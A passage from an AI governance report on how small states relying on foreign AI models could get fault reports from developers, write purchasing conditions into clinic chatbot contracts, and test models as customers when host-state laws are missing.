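If developers reported faults directly, other countries would not have to depend on the host state. A developer that confirmed a fault would send the same notice to the contact point of every country where people use the affected version. These notices would have to be compulsory, as Gomez and colleagues argue for incident reports in general. Evidence on legal reporting duties in other fields is encouraging. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration because the law requires it. They also cite a study in which identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average after US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general.

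Direct reporting by the developer has two weaknesses for a relying state. It cannot replace reports from clinics, because the developer would not have known about the insulin cases until someone told it. The host state could also forbid the developer from reporting, since a government that can order a company to cut off foreign users in an evening can probably order it to keep a security fault from them.

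Purchasing conditions are the most practical of these measures for a small state, because it can impose them without passing a law. The clinic contract could require the local company to:

- state which model version it uses and announce any change in advance
- keep its logs for at least six months
- report suspected injuries to the contact point within two days
- obtain the developer's written agreement to answer the contact point's questions
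- keep a fallback service ready

The requirement to keep logs matters because the developer's logs may be gone by the time a clinic files a report. Anthropic, for example, requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days. The developer's agreement is the hardest clause to obtain, since a local company with one small contract has little bargaining power. Ten governments that put the same clause in every tender would have a better chance, and a large reseller might accept it for all of them. These contract terms would not cover the chatbots that citizens choose for themselves.

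### What could start now and what needs a law

Ten relying states could begin with a written agreement to name contact points, use the same record, search each other's cases and share the cost of assessments. An evaluating institute could promise to list the languages, uses and versions it tested and to answer questions by a set date. The relying states' governments could add the purchasing conditions to their next contracts. None of this would need the host state's consent except the institute's promise, which its own government might overrule.

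Other parts need legislation. Developers that are not under contract will not reliably hand over version histories and logs unless a law obliges them, and their reports will lack detail until a law limits how others can use those reports. Officials in the host state need legal authority to send a company's confidential information abroad. Relying states need data protection rules that let patients' conversations cross a border, and a legal basis for blocking a service if they want to be able to do so. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, found enforcement to be "largely absent" and disclosure hard to encourage.

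If the host state passes none of these laws, the relying states can still investigate as ordinary customers. They can buy access to a model and ask it the same question 500 times in two languages, and that comparison alone would have exposed the wrong verb. But they could not test a version the developer had withdrawn or see the safeguards on the developer's side, so they would often find a fault without learning whether an update had caused it.
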